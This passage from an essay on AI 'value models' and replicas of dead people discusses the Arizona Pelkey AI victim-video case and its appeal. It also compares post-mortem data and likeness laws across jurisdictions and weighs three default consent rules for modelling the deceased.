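An American court has already had to decide how much weight to give words that relatives attributed to a dead man. Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, died in a road-rage shooting in Arizona in November 2021. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that a jury convicted Gabriel Horcasitas, but a court threw out the verdicts because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter in 2025.

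Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, didn't know what to say at the sentencing and thought of having her brother speak for himself. The family used AI to make a video in which an imitation of his face and voice addressed the court. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the avatar recited a script Wales had written. The avatar was therefore a digital replica, not a model of his values, and the message of forgiveness was Wales's idea of what he would have said.

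The video began with the avatar explaining that AI had recreated Pelkey. It included real footage from his life and described itself as "a true representation" of him, unlike how he had been portrayed in court. According to NPR's *After an Arizona man was shot*, Wales's lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, had hesitated when she heard about the plan the night before because she had never heard of anyone doing this in an Arizona court.

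ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing* quotes Judge Todd Lang as saying "I love that AI." He added that the forgiveness felt genuine. News-Press NOW reported his remark that the family had wanted the maximum sentence but had still let Pelkey speak "from his heart as you saw it". Lang then sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years, a year more than the prosecutors had asked for.

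The judge's last remark suggests he knew the words reflected the family's view of Pelkey, but he still treated them as evidence of Pelkey's character.

Horcasitas filed a notice of appeal on 1 May 2025, according to the docket in *State v. Horcasitas* (Arizona Court of Appeals, 2026). The state and Pelkey's family argued that the video was clearly credited to his sister and was no different from other videos that courts see at sentencing (Mealey's, *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal*, 2026). On 30 September 2026, three appeal judges upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence and ordered a new one. They found that Lang had relied on the video and that it was unreliable. The court also thought the video carried "undue emotional weight", according to *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026). Wales responded that her brother's "sentiment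 does not change".

The case shows the limits of labelling. Everyone in court knew the video was AI-generated, but the label didn't make clear whose opinion they were hearing. If Wales had said in her own voice that she thought her brother would have forgiven Horcasitas, the judge could have weighed that as a sister's belief.

A value model trained on Pelkey's messages would have been slightly easier to examine, because lawyers could have tested it against things he was known to have said. But his family would still have chosen which messages to include and which of many possible answers to play, and Horcasitas's lawyer couldn't have questioned Pelkey about any of it.

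### What the law protects after death

The GDPR's preamble says that the Regulation doesn't apply to dead people's personal data and that member states may make their own rules for it. American states protect the dead mainly through laws on name and likeness.

| Place | Protection after death |
|---|---|
| Ireland and the United Kingdom | Data protection law covers only living people |
| Denmark | Data protection law continues to apply for ten years |
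| France | People can leave directions about their data; without them, heirs have limited powers, such as settling the estate and closing accounts |
| Spain | Relatives and heirs can ask for access, correction or deletion, unless the person had forbidden it |
| Tennessee | Rights in name, photograph, voice and likeness pass to heirs for ten years, and last longer if they keep using them commercially |
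| California | Heirs control commercial use of the person's identity, and digital replicas in films and recordings, for 70 years, if the identity had commercial value |
| New York | Heirs of performers and of people whose identity had commercial value control its commercial use for 40 years |

If Nuala died in Sligo, the data protection rights that let her challenge her model would end. Declan would keep his rights over the story of his arrest, but he couldn't use them to have the rest of her interview deleted.

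American research rules also stop applying at death, because the Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual. An ethics committee can keep protecting participants who have died, and a university can keep its promises to them, but the Common Rule doesn't require either. However, the federal health privacy rule protects medical records for 50 years after a patient's death.

Like the replica laws for the living, the likeness laws would do little to restrict a text-only model of Nuala, even if she had lived in California. These laws mostly protect the income of celebrities' heirs. Nuala was an ambulance dispatcher and wasn't famous, so her identity probably has no commercial value. In most of these places, someone could sell access to her opinions after her death, as long as he left out her name and picture and had obtained the material lawfully.

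### Three default rules

Lawmakers who wanted to fill this gap would have to decide what happens when someone dies without leaving instructions. They could forbid a model unless the person had given permission, let her heirs decide, or allow a model unless she had refused.

A rough calculation shows how the three rules compare. Suppose that 59 out of 100 people would object to a model of themselves, as in Iwasaki's survey, and the other 41 would accept one. Suppose also that one in ten people in each group records their wish, and that everyone respects it. For the rest, assume that heirs guess the person's wish correctly 68% of the time, as relatives do with medical choices.

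| Default rule | Modelled against their wishes | Not modelled although they would have agreed |
|---|---|---|
| No model without prior permission | 0 | 37 |
| Heirs decide | 17 | 12 |
| Allowed unless refused | 53 | 0 |

Allowing models unless the person refused does worst by a wide margin. Letting heirs decide produces the fewest mistakes, 29 compared with 37 for requiring prior permission. But prior permission is better if modelling someone against her wishes is more than about one and a half times as bad as losing a model she would have accepted. It probably is that much worse, since an unwanted model may reveal things she kept from her relatives all her life, while losing an acceptable one mainly deprives her relatives of some comfort.

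The estimate for heirs is also generous, because they may want the comfort of talking to her, or the licence fee, and either could affect their guess about what she would have wanted. The rules would also change people's behaviour. Companies would have a reason to ask customers while they are alive if they needed permission to build a model, but a reason not to mention the possibility if they could build one unless someone objected.

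The requirement for prior permission needs a time limit, or a historian couldn't build a model of Charles Darwin from his letters. Denmark's ten-year limit seems too short for a value model, because Nuala's brother and friends may outlive her by decades.

Supporters of informed consent with controlled access would naturally choose prior permission. On the consent form, participants could state what should happen to their models after death and name someone to decide for them. Stanford promises to honour withdrawals for 25 years, but that is of no use to a participant who dies in the second year without having named anyone. A committee could still approve studies of archives whose authors died long ago, just as it can waive consent for the living.

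Under the ownership view, Nuala's heirs would control the model because they inherit her property. She could order them in her will to delete it, but if she left no will, they could license it to the insurance advertiser. Her creditors might also have a claim on it. In 2021 the US Tax Court valued Michael Jackson's image and likeness at about $4 million for estate tax, and heirs who owe tax on a likeness have a reason to make money from it. Jurcys and colleagues could argue that heirs don't inherit the model, since they compare a twin to an arm or a face, which nobody inherits.

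In Ireland, a person's legal rights over their data end when they die. A company there could build a model of a dead woman from data it had lawfully obtained, even if she had told it not to. Those who think data rights should govern such models would have to extend the rights beyond death, as France does by letting people leave directions and name someone to carry them out. The person named should be able to inspect, pause or delete the model, but not license it, because the rights exist to protect the person represented, not to provide her family with an income.

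A ban on models made without permission would seem to cover models of dead people who never gave it. But Onwurah lists "deceased individuals" among the possible exemptions from consent. If Parliament exempted them completely, a company that Nuala had refused all her life could lawfully build her twin as soon as she died. A narrower exemption could be limited to people who died long ago and left no refusal.
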